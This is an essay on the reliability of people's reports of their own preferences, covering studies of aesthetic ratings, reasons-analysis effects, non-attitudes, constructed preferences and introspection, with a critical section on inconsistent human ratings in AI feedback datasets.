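Rating an experience as it happens avoids most of the memory problem, but the act of rating could spoil the experience. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, tested this with 50 people and 30 half-minute clips of landscapes and dance. Half of the participants turned a dial to rate their enjoyment from moment to moment, then gave each clip an overall rating. The others gave only the overall rating. After a break, everyone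 watched the clips again and used the dial.

Using the dial made no detectable difference to the overall ratings or to how much people agreed with one another. This is reassuring for short clips, but with 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Turning a dial for half a minute is also much less of a burden than turning one for two hours. Isik and Vessel also found that some viewers moved the dial constantly while others changed it slowly. A flat line could therefore mean that someone's enjoyment was steady, or that she doesn't report every small change.

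The two questions also differed in content. Viewers used the dial to rate their enjoyment, while the overall question was about the intensity of the aesthetic experience, which they could rate highly because a clip was profound or moving. So a researcher couldn't attribute a gap between a viewer's average dial position and her final rating entirely to memory. To measure the effect of timing, the researcher would have to keep the wording the same.

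For still pictures, timing may matter less. Irvin (2014), in *Is Aesthetic Experience Possible?*, describes an experiment in which ratings of paintings seen for a tenth of a second correlated highly with ratings made after unlimited viewing. Irvin takes this as a sign that much aesthetic judgment is coarse, since viewers seem not to revise their first impressions much as they notice more detail. Brief viewing may therefore be enough for a researcher who only wants a ranking. It is less useful for measuring how much pleasure a painting gives, because every rating could rise with longer looking and leave the correlation just as high.

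Asking in the moment leads to errors of its own. *Don't Tell Us How Strong It Feels!* (2026), a study of an alternative to rating scales, notes that people tend to report more negative feelings the first time they answer than they do later. A researcher who compares the first day of a diary study with the last could easily mistake this drop for an improvement in mood.

### Asking for reasons

Timothy Wilson and his colleagues suspected that asking people to think about their reasons and write them down before answering could make their answers worse.

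In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who teach the procedure to psychology students, the five jams ranged from the experts' top choice to one ranked about 45th. After tasting the jams, some students wrote about why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. Then everyone rated the jams.

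The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings when the students hadn't analysed their reasons, and only 0.11 when they had. In a second study, with 243 students, analysing reasons also moved their choices of college courses away from expert opinion.

The experts' rankings don't measure how much students enjoy the jams. A student who prefers the 32nd-ranked jam has made no mistake if it really does taste better to her. Wilson and his colleagues acknowledged this objection, and in the poster study they tried to find a better standard by asking whether people were still happy with their choice weeks later.

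#### The poster study

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia took part one at a time, each sitting about three metres from five posters. Two showed paintings that had been popular in a pretest, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises. The other three were humorous and much less popular. For most of the women, these were a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break".

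Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, supposedly to organise their thoughts. The other 21 wrote about their major, their university and their career plans. The experimenter threw the reasons in the bin, and each woman rated the posters anonymously from 1 to 9.

The experimenter then said that the study was over and, as a surprise, offered each woman a poster to take home. She left the room while the woman chose. The posters were rolled up with only their blank sides showing, so the experimenter couldn't tell which one was missing until she counted them later. Near the end of the semester, an average of 25 days after the session, a different experimenter telephoned and reached 40 of the women. The first eight participants had waited about six months, but excluding them made little difference. The caller asked whether they still had the poster, had hung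 it up and planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it.

| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the Monet (1 to 9) | 7.48 | 6.59 |
| Liking for the Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 |
| Liking for the humorous posters | 3.76 to 4.00 | 4.83 to 6.17 |
| Took the Monet | 62% | 41% |
| Took the Van Gogh | 33% | 23% |
| Took a humorous poster | 5% | 36% |
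| Later satisfaction (average of standard scores) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Eight of the 22 women who had given reasons took a humorous poster, compared with one of the 21 who hadn't. The women who gave reasons were also less satisfied when the caller reached them, even though before choosing they had rated the posters they took at least as highly as the other group had rated theirs.

Wilson and colleagues think that people often don't know why they like a picture, so they write down whatever is plausible and easy to put into words. It is easier to say what is good about a cat saying "Gimme a Break" than what is good about water lilies. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, while for the paintings the numbers were closer. They then adopted the attitude that their reasons implied. Once they had the poster at home, they stopped analysing it,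 went back to their usual way of responding to pictures, and found the joke less funny.

The ratings closely fit the middle step of this explanation. A coder read each woman's reasons and estimated how much she liked each poster, and these estimates correlated 0.93 with the women's own ratings. Writing reasons must have had some effect on the ratings, because the researchers chose at random who would write them and the two groups' ratings differed. The correlation alone wouldn't show this, since the women's feelings could have produced both the reasons and the ratings.

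The last step has less support. If women regretted their posters because giving reasons had led them to choose humorous ones, the dissatisfaction should be concentrated among those who took a humorous poster. But the women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also a little less satisfied than average, and the study found no significant difference between poster types in how much giving reasons lowered satisfaction. Only six women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster answered the telephone, so the data are weak evidence either way. Irvin nevertheless summarises the study as though it had shown that the dissatisfaction was concentrated in that group.

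#### How firm these results are

The samples were small. The published test for the difference in choices would have just missed the usual threshold for significance if one of the eight women had picked a Monet instead. The later satisfaction result depends on 40 telephone calls.

An MIT Press Reader article arguing against unconscious decision making raises two problems with the jam study. Students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected the experimenters to check whether the two agreed. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may not have remembered the jams clearly when they wrote. Five students in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is far too few to settle whether the timing mattered.

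The poster study deals with these problems better. The women wrote their reasons with the posters in front of them, watched the experimenter throw the sheets away, and rated the posters anonymously. They might still have wanted to be consistent for their own sake, but that would be one way asking for reasons changes answers, not a flaw in the experiment.

In a later experiment that looks similar, Giblin, Morewedge and Norton (2013, *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering*) had some of their 133 students think carefully about five posters before choosing one, and others let their minds wander until a poster came to mind. The two groups tended to choose different posters but liked them about equally (5.69 and 5.67 out of 7) and valued them at about the same price. This shows that careful thought doesn't always reduce satisfaction. However, unlike in the 1993 study, nobody wrote down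 reasons, and the students rated their satisfaction immediately, when Wilson's explanation doesn't predict a difference.

A more popular claim, that people make better complex decisions if they distract themselves and leave the work to the unconscious, has done badly in testing. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 participants that found no advantage to distraction. But the poster study doesn't depend on that claim, because its participants could initially like a poster and find it hard to explain why even if the unconscious doesn't solve problems for them.

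Asking for reasons can probably change ratings, since it has done so with several kinds of object. It is much less certain that the new ratings are worse.

#### Reasons for liking and reasons for disliking

If people rely on whichever reasons come easily, asking why they like a picture should favour the one that is easier to talk about, and asking why they dislike it should count against that same picture. Ayumi Yamada tested this with 129 students and two paintings by Mondrian, one of a recognisable wood and an abstract work called *New York City*. One group explained what they liked about the paintings, another explained what they disliked, and a third just looked. *Talking about art can alter our appreciation of it* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that, when choosing a favourite, students who had explained their likes leaned towards the wood, while those who had explained their dislikes leaned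 towards the abstract work.

It is unclear what the students had to choose. Jarrett writes that everyone picked a favourite, but Irvin quotes the task as choosing the piece "they liked [or disliked] the most". If the second group had to pick the painting they disliked most, the groups differed in the final question as well as in the reasons, and either difference could have produced the reversal. A related claim is that people asked to choose and people asked to reject will both pick the option with more good and bad features. Researchers who repeated the original work with about a thousand people found no consistent support for it. These are reasons for caution about the size of Yamada's effect, although its direction fits the poster study.

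Expertise seems to protect people's ratings from the effects of giving reasons. McGlone, Kobrynowicz and Alexander (2005), in *A certain Je Ne Sais Quoi*, found that giving reasons lowered novices' ratings of abstract art but not of figurative art, and had no effect on experts' ratings. The poster study provides weaker evidence for the same pattern. Giving reasons cut the average rating of the paintings from 7.39 to 5.56 among women who had taken few art courses, but hardly changed it among those who had taken more.

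Researchers can still ask why, because a critic or a designer needs reasons, even though people may invent some of them. The simplest precaution is to collect ratings for the whole set before asking for any reasons, because McGlone and colleagues also found that explaining one abstract work changed how novices rated the next one, which they hadn't explained. Researchers who want people to reflect before rating can ask them to attend to how a poster makes them feel, without asking why. According to Wilson and colleagues, that kind of reflection doesn't disrupt people's attitudes in the same way.

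### When two people both answer 7

If the woman and the next visitor both give the harbour a 7, they may not be enjoying it equally. She might reserve 10 for the best picture she has ever seen, while he uses it for the best one in the shop. If a 10 stands for 100 units of pleasure on her scale and 50 on his, and each of them uses the scale evenly, her 7 means 70 units and his means 35. The mismatch is hard to detect because nobody has such units to measure pleasure with.

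Some people rate more generously than others. This doesn't matter when a researcher compares one person's ratings with each other, as long as that person uses the scale consistently. It also matters little in a randomized experiment, because generous and strict raters should end up in each group in similar numbers. It is a problem when the researcher compares groups that already differ, such as two countries or patients and healthy people. Rescaling the ratings so that each person has the same average and spread could correct for this, but it would also erase any real difference in how much pleasure people generally feel.

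Linda Bartoshuk, a psychologist who studies taste, and her colleagues tried to fix this with a scale that runs from the strongest disliking to the strongest liking of any kind that the person can recall or imagine, instead of from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". The visitor might think of the day his daughter was born and rate the harbour against that. This stops him from using 10 for the best poster in the shop, so his scale depends less on what he happens to be looking at.

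The repair works only if the remembered experiences are about equally strong in the groups being compared, or at least don't vary with what the researcher is studying. A depressed patient might feel every pleasure half as strongly as his neighbour does. If the poster gives him 20 units of pleasure and his best remembered experience gave him 40, he rates the poster halfway up the scale. His neighbour, with 40 and 80, gives it the same rating, so the researcher finds no difference between them. People also have to recall the anchor, so their ratings are again subject to errors of memory.

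*Don't Tell Us How Strong It Feels!* tries to do without numerical ratings. People see pictures and say only whether each one makes them feel pleasant or unpleasant, while a computer records how long they take. A statistical model treats each answer as the result of evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. It uses the answers and response times to estimate how fast the evidence builds and, separately, how much evidence the person needs before answering. This way, a cautious person's slow answers shouldn't be mistaken for weak feelings.

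When the researchers compared these estimates with questionnaires from 191 people, they found clear evidence for only one correlation. People who reported more pleasure from things as they happened were slower to accumulate evidence that a picture was unpleasant (r = −0.26). The researchers argue that their method puts everyone's speed on a common scale, so one person can meaningfully be called twice as fast as another. Even if that is right, recognising a feeling twice as quickly doesn't mean feeling it twice as strongly, and the researchers avoid calling their measure one of emotional intensity.

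## Checking that there is a stable response to report

Suppose the woman says "harbour" today and "squares" when the researcher asks her in the shop again next week. She may have had no settled response on either day, or she may have had one and slipped once. Her first answer would look the same in both cases, so he can only find out by asking again. What he should change when he asks depends on which he suspects.

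### Answers from people who have no view

A *non-attitude* is an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the question, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea famous in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had all tossed coins.

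Converse also noticed that people's first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If their opinions had been drifting, the second answers should have predicted the third better, because they were more recent. He concluded that on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power, fewer than 20% of people had real opinions and the rest answered at random. This model fitted the three rounds of answers almost perfectly.

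Other political scientists have replied that most people do have opinions but report them with random error, for instance because the questions are vague. The two accounts are hard to tell apart. If 30% of people have fixed views, split evenly between the sides, and the rest choose at random, then 65% will take the same side twice, which is Converse's 13 in 20. But the figure would also be 65% if everyone had a view, also split evenly, and gave the answer that matched it about 77% of the time. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because both accounts predict the same mix of answers over three rounds. They first differ after a fourth round, when the share of people who had chosen each side twice would be 26% if most people answer at random and 18% if everyone has a view.

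Converse also found that people who had brought up an issue without prompting gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it. So the questions weren't too vague for everyone, although people who care about an issue may also make fewer errors when answering.

A poster that someone is looking at is more concrete than electricity policy, so non-attitudes should be less common in the museum shop, though they can still occur there.

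### Preferences that people build while answering

A person without a settled preference may still form one when somebody asks. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic illustrates this with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says that they are nothing until he calls them. If the first umpire is right about preferences, the woman already has a preference but may misreport it. If the second is right, she already has one and knows it directly. If the third is right, she has a *constructed preference*, which she forms while answering.

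Slovic thinks people are most likely to form a preference only when asked for one if the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The main evidence is that people's rankings can change with the method of asking, as they do with gambles. In one experiment he describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. People can easily think of noble reasons to choose clean air, and they can use the existing prices of computers as a guide when pricing one.

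If the researcher asked often enough and averaged the answers, most of the random error would cancel out, but the influence of the particular question would remain. If the woman bases her price for the harbour on what posters usually cost, she will probably do the same next week and reach a similar price. Her average price would then be a reliable answer to the pricing question, but it might not agree with her choices.

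Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference can still contain real information. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about people's ratings of AI systems, discusses someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. It is often reasonable to say that she weakly prefers A and that different considerations come to mind each time. But if she chooses A whenever it appears first, and it appears first in 75% of the contexts, the figure reflects only the order in which the options were presented.

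People may also settle on a preference with practice. Economists eventually got rid of preference reversals in experimental markets that had repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have worked out what they wanted, or they may just have learned to avoid the penalties.

If people are going to construct their preferences anyway, a researcher could help them do it well. Slovic and two colleagues recommended this for putting values on the environment. The researcher would take people through each part of the problem before asking for an overall judgment. This may well give a more defensible answer, but the researcher can't present it as a measurement of a response people already had.

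### Four ways to ask again

The simplest check is to repeat the item exactly. Someone who answers at random will often contradict herself, which someone with a settled response rarely does. The gap between the two has to be long enough that the respondent can't recall her first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a gap of at least 20 other items, or one to two weeks for more thorough research. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

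The researcher also has to work out how much agreement would occur by chance. A visitor who says "like" to 90% of posters at random, without looking at them, will give the same answer twice 82% of the time. An exact repeat also can't show whether a visitor's answers depend on the wording or layout, because neither changes.

Rewording a question can reveal that a person's answers depend on the wording. In a well-known example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate. But it is hard to write two versions that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "harmfulness" and "how dangerous" as equivalent, but an insult can be harmful without being dangerous, so a rater who scores it differently on the two may be reading carefully.

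A third check is to swap the positions of the options. A visitor who always picks the poster on the left looks perfectly consistent if the researcher repeats each pair in the same order. If the researcher swaps the posters, the visitor contradicts herself every time, whereas someone tossing a coin does so only about half the time. Contradictions in well over half of the swapped pairs therefore suggest that the visitor is choosing by position.

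Finally, the researcher can ask about related items. If the woman likes the harbour because she enjoys quiet scenes with water, she should tend to like a lake at dawn too. Unrelated answers to several such pictures would suggest that she has no general preference for quiet water scenes. This check is less useful for taste than for political values, because she might love this harbour and be bored by every other one.

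She could pass all four checks while answering a different question. Suppose she rates every poster by how well it would suit her sister's hallway. Her ratings will be the same next week, in either order and under most rewordings, and similar posters will get similar scores. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each rater may be consistent, but they will disagree because they are judging different things. The researcher can detect this by interviewing people about how they understood the question, or by looking for items that two groups answer differently despite answering the rest alike.

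### How random error hides a correlation

If the repeated ratings agree only moderately, the researcher can still use them, but their correlations with other measures will tend to be too low. A correlation compares how much two measures vary together with how much each of them varies in total. Random error increases the total variation without making the measures vary together, so it reduces the correlation:

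observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose that ratings of posters have a reliability of 0.64, and that the time visitors spend looking at each poster has a reliability of 0.49. The square root of 0.64 × 0.49 is 0.56, so even if the true correlation were perfect, the researcher could expect to observe only 0.56. If he observes 0.30, the formula gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.54 (0.30 ÷ 0.56).

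The "true" correlation is between true scores, which are only averages, so a value of 0.54 doesn't show that either measure reflects pleasure. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a good lunch makes people both rate posters more highly and linger in front of them, the lunch could account for some of the 0.30. And if visitors remembered and repeated their earlier ratings, the reliability of the ratings might appear to be 0.81 instead of 0.64, and the researcher would calculate a true correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.54.

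Non-attitudes make the corrected figure harder to interpret. Suppose that half the visitors have settled responses and report them perfectly, while the other half answer at random with the same average and spread. The ratings then have a reliability of 0.5. If the settled visitors' ratings correlate at 0.60 with an error-free measure, the correlation across all visitors will be 0.30, and the formula will correct it to 0.42. That figure is too low for the visitors with settled responses, and it doesn't apply to the others, who have no responses to measure.

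### Contradictory ratings in two AI datasets

Many developers train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a system's responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which responses people will rate higher, and the developers train the system to give responses that the reward model predicts will be rated highly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have worked hard on how to combine these ratings but have neglected to ask whether the ratings reflect preferences at all.

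The researchers looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people state what they value in AI systems and score the responses they get in conversations with them. In PluriHarms, 100 people score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and they called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

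Some of these people had a good reason to give different scores. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had both identical prompts and identical responses. The PluriHarms comparisons involved just seven pairs of prompts, and for four of these the researchers themselves expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. For example, they thought a request about the personal details that a school records should score higher than one about how it records grades. Going by the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" are cases in which someone rated the prompts in the expected order. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its version doesn't fit the paper's totals.)

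The PRISM count is also uncertain. An appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity, 55% of them inconsistent, and the paper doesn't clearly explain why this set is so much larger. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% and seems to fit the larger set better.

The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a fairer test. In 47 of 281 comparisons (17%), the two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. However, only one researcher judged which prompts were equivalent. On average, people scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

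#### The 44 exact repeats

The best evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt from the same AI system, and the two scores differed by between 15 and 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
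| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a misunderstood task | 4 (9%) | A reply that just repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

The scores 10, 50 and 100 can't all accurately express a single settled response to the greeting, but the rater may still have had one. She might have given 100 because the greeting did all that a greeting should, 50 because it was neither good nor bad, and 10 because it told her nothing. In that case the problem would be an unclear scale, and better instructions might fix it.

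The researchers called such cases non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference someone might have about a greeting. They then report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, and take the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme. This is close to circular, because they used the content to decide the category. They acknowledge that their categories are interpretations, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

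The percentages in the table also don't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers chose these 44 cases because the scores differed, and left out exact repeats where people gave similar scores. The 25 non-attitudes would be half of all exact repeats if there were 50 in total, but 2.5% if there were 1,000.

#### Dropping the inconsistent raters

In the paper's most alarming result, filtering out the more inconsistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and used a score of 50 as the dividing line. An appendix reports 17 changed verdicts with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones, but doesn't give the total number of prompts. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the researchers dropped the same number of raters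 at random, which matters because panels of five will sometimes disagree by chance.

PluriHarms raters never scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency across prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm. They divided the variance of a person's scores on that theme by the variance they would expect for a random set of prompts that the same person had scored. They treated a high ratio as a sign of unstable answers.

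But a rater can get a high ratio by carefully distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones. Suppose two raters both use the whole scale across the dataset, so each has an expected variance of 900. On five prompts about self-harm, ordered from mildest to most severe, the first rater gives 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100, and the second gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Their variances are 2 and 200, so the second rater's ratio is 100 times higher, though she might give exactly the same scores next week. The first rater's scores are so close to the top of the scale that he has little room to be inconsistent.

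This could help explain why raters with higher ratios gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are biased towards leniency. But filtering them out may mostly remove people who are more lenient, in which case the changed verdicts would reflect a real disagreement about harm. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it's an open question whether doing so would produce a better one.

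#### Inattention and better models of error

Inattention is a simpler explanation for the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that the contradictions depend on wording and content. It is therefore unlikely that a few careless people produced them all, but brief lapses are still possible, since someone can pass an attention check and then rush through a later item.

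Another objection is that statistical models can already reduce reliance on noisy answers by giving each rater her own error rate and each item its own difficulty. The researchers agree that such models exist but argue that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment. A developer should discard an answer that reflects no underlying response, but may be able to use one that depends on the wording, provided the wording stays fixed. They add that standard error models work poorly when errors lean in one direction, though their evidence that the errors do so depends on the questionable ratio.

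The distinction is worth keeping, but a statistical model can include it. Converse's model did, with one group of people who had fixed views and another who answered at random. Developers mostly lack the data to fit such a model. If each person rates each item once, a model can detect that someone disagrees with everyone else, but it can't easily distinguish unusual tastes from random answers. Repeating a few items would help, because a person with unusual tastes would tend to give the same answers again.

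## Testing whether a correct report is correct for the right reason

The researcher has to find out what a person's answers depend on. The woman in the museum shop relied on the bestseller cards, and the researcher would not have discovered this by repeating the questions or by counting her correct answers before the manager moved the cards.

Her report "harbour" is correct for the right reason if her response to the posters produced it and a different response would have produced a different report. She could meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose she likes the harbour more and says so because she does, but her sister would have talked her into the harbour if she had liked the squares more. She would have said "harbour" either way, so the researcher can't learn from her answer which poster she likes more.

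A report can meet this standard without introspective access. If the woman's sister sees her smile at the harbour and says "You like that one", the woman may simply agree. Her report still depends on her response, because if she had smiled at the squares, her sister would have named the squares. That is enough for a researcher who only needs a proxy, but not for one who wants to know whether people have a way of knowing their own minds that isn't available to observers.

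### Knowing what one likes and knowing why

Someone can be right about liking a picture but wrong about why, like the viewer who credited Cézanne's colour. Wilson and colleagues suspected the same of the women in their poster study, whose preferences seemed to change when they gave reasons.

Most of the famous evidence against self-knowledge concerns how people explain their reactions. Psychologists can test these explanations by experiment. If visitors say they like the harbour for its light, psychologists can show some of them a version with flat grey light and see whether they like it less. They have no comparable way to check the liking itself. So evidence that people are bad at explaining their reactions doesn't show that they misreport them.

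*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known attack on people's explanations of themselves, but it largely accepts this distinction. Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows more than an observer about his own emotions, evaluations and plans. But they also review experiments in which a treatment changed people's behaviour without changing what they said about their feelings. In one, some volunteers were given only a flimsy reason to accept a second round of electric shocks. During that round they learned faster than volunteers with a good reason, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, but they didn't report significantly less pain. So Nisbett and Wilson allow that people may sometimes be wrong about their reactions as well as the causes.

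### The argument that even correct explanations are lucky

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for a reason, they work out what would plausibly cause a reaction like theirs, mostly from theories they share with everyone around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies hadn't been there.

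People often explain their reactions correctly because the shared theories they rely on are often sensible. Nisbett and Wilson argue that even a correct explanation of this kind is not based on introspection, because the person would have given it whether or not it was true in his case. The card reader's report has the same fault, though it concerns the reaction itself rather than its cause.

A 1931 experiment shows how a correct explanation can fail in this way. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When he pressed them about how they had thought of it, slightly less than a third mentioned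 his hint.

Maier had also given some people a useless hint before the useful one, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that even the people who correctly credited the moving cord, and so seemed to know what had helped them, had just picked the most plausible hint they could remember.

#### The stocking study

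In the most famous of their own small studies, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett, cited in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

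The percentages correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. Moving 11 people from the right-hand pairs to the left-hand ones would produce that even split, so position may have changed as few as 11 people's choices. In that case, most of the others were right to deny its influence. Anyone who credited a finer weave was still mistaken, since the stockings were identical. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

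The position effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. Nakajima and colleagues cite one replication with mixed results and another, using athletic socks, that found a preference for the right only among people in a hurry. Another researcher found that shoppers in American supermarkets favoured the middle. In an earlier study in a mock shop, Nakajima and two other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, which led people to pick up items with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, and those using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost. Some position effects may therefore be more about reach than judgments of quality, though reach can't easily explain why someone would call a pair of stockings the best.

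*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, argues that introspection concerns the process of deciding, and that sceptics wrongly fault people for not knowing what caused that process. Suppose a shopper handles the stockings from left to right, and the last pair feels softest because it came last. If she says she chose it because it felt softest, she may be describing her decision accurately without knowing why the stockings felt that way. The paper also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

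This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't make the shopper's answer a measure of quality. Position produced the feeling of softness, so she would have picked a different pair if the interviewer had rearranged them. The defence also assumes that she felt the softness before she chose. She may instead have reached for the right-hand pair and thought of softness only when the interviewer asked for a reason.

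#### The *Rabbit, Run* study

In the stocking study, people overlooked something that had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also tested whether people would credit something that had not influenced them. They had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the whole extract, while others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either.

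Neither passage detectably changed how the students rated the extract's emotional impact; average ratings differed by less than 0.1 on a 7-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked the passages saw them afterwards and predicted nearly the same effects as the other students had reported, which suggests that both groups were relying on a common idea of what makes a story sadder.

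The students could have been partly right. A reader might find the crib passage upsetting when she reaches it but be thinking only of the drowning by the end, and so give the same rating as someone who never read about the crib. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that students may have guessed the researchers expected the passages to matter.

These studies show that people can be badly wrong about what influenced them, but not how often this happens. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes (though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports). In the one exception they found, most students who watched a slightly out-of-focus film correctly said that the blur hadn't affected their ratings.

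### Looking where the common theory fails

Suppose a woman says "like" or "dislike" to each of 100 posters, and the common theory of what people like correctly predicts 80 of her responses. The other 20 are *conflict cases*, where she says the opposite of what the theory predicts.

If she uses only the theory, she gets 80 right in total but none of the conflict cases. If she ignores the theory and relies on access to her own taste that is right three times in four, she gets 75 right in total, including 15 conflict cases. A researcher who looked only at the totals would think that she knew her own taste better when she used the theory.

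The table adds two more reporters. One tosses a coin, and the other uses the theory half the time and her imperfect access the other half.

| How she answers | Correct where the theory is right (of 80) | Correct in conflict cases (of 20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory only | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Imperfect access only | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Half theory, half access | 70 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| Coin toss | 40 | 10 | 50 |

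The conflict cases can mislead too if the researcher looks at nothing else. The coin tosser gets 10 of them right and the half-and-half reporter only 7.5, although half of her answers depend on her response. A better measure is how often she agrees with the theory when it is right about her, minus how often she agrees with it when it is wrong:

- **Theory only:** 100% − 100% = 0
- **Imperfect access only:** 75% − 25% = 50 points
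- **Half theory, half access:** 87.5% − 62.5% = 25 points
- **Coin toss:** 50% − 50% = 0

This measure holds the theory's prediction fixed and compares cases where her response differs, as the standard for a right reason requires. The coin tosser and the theory user get no credit, and the half-and-half reporter gets half as much as the woman who relies on access alone. The measure needs enough conflict cases, because a coin tosser will get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, but three or more out of four about 31% of the time.

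But the researcher can't find the conflict cases without knowing what her response was, and if he knew that, he wouldn't need her report. Explanations are less of a problem, because an experiment can show whether the crib passage or the position of the stockings had an effect. For pleasure, he can try to change the response without changing the usual theory. He could let a visitor eat chocolate until she tires of it, then ask her to rate another piece. If she still says 9 because everyone knows chocolate is delicious, her rating depends on the theory. But if her rating drops, she may just be using a better theory, since everyone also knows that people tire of chocolate.

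### Comparing people with informed observers

A second test is to compare the person's report with other people's guesses. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. If an outsider can do equally well from the description, the person's accuracy is no reason to credit her with special access.

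Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tried this with women who read a long file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants judged the applicant in four ways and reported how each fact had influenced each judgment. Observers who hadn't read the file estimated what effect such facts would have on them. The researchers then correlated the average reports with the observers' average estimates and with the facts' true average effects:

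| Judgment | Participants' reports and true effects | Participants' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials should count. But the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other judgments, participants and observers were wrong in much the same way. Both groups seem to have drawn on the same theories.

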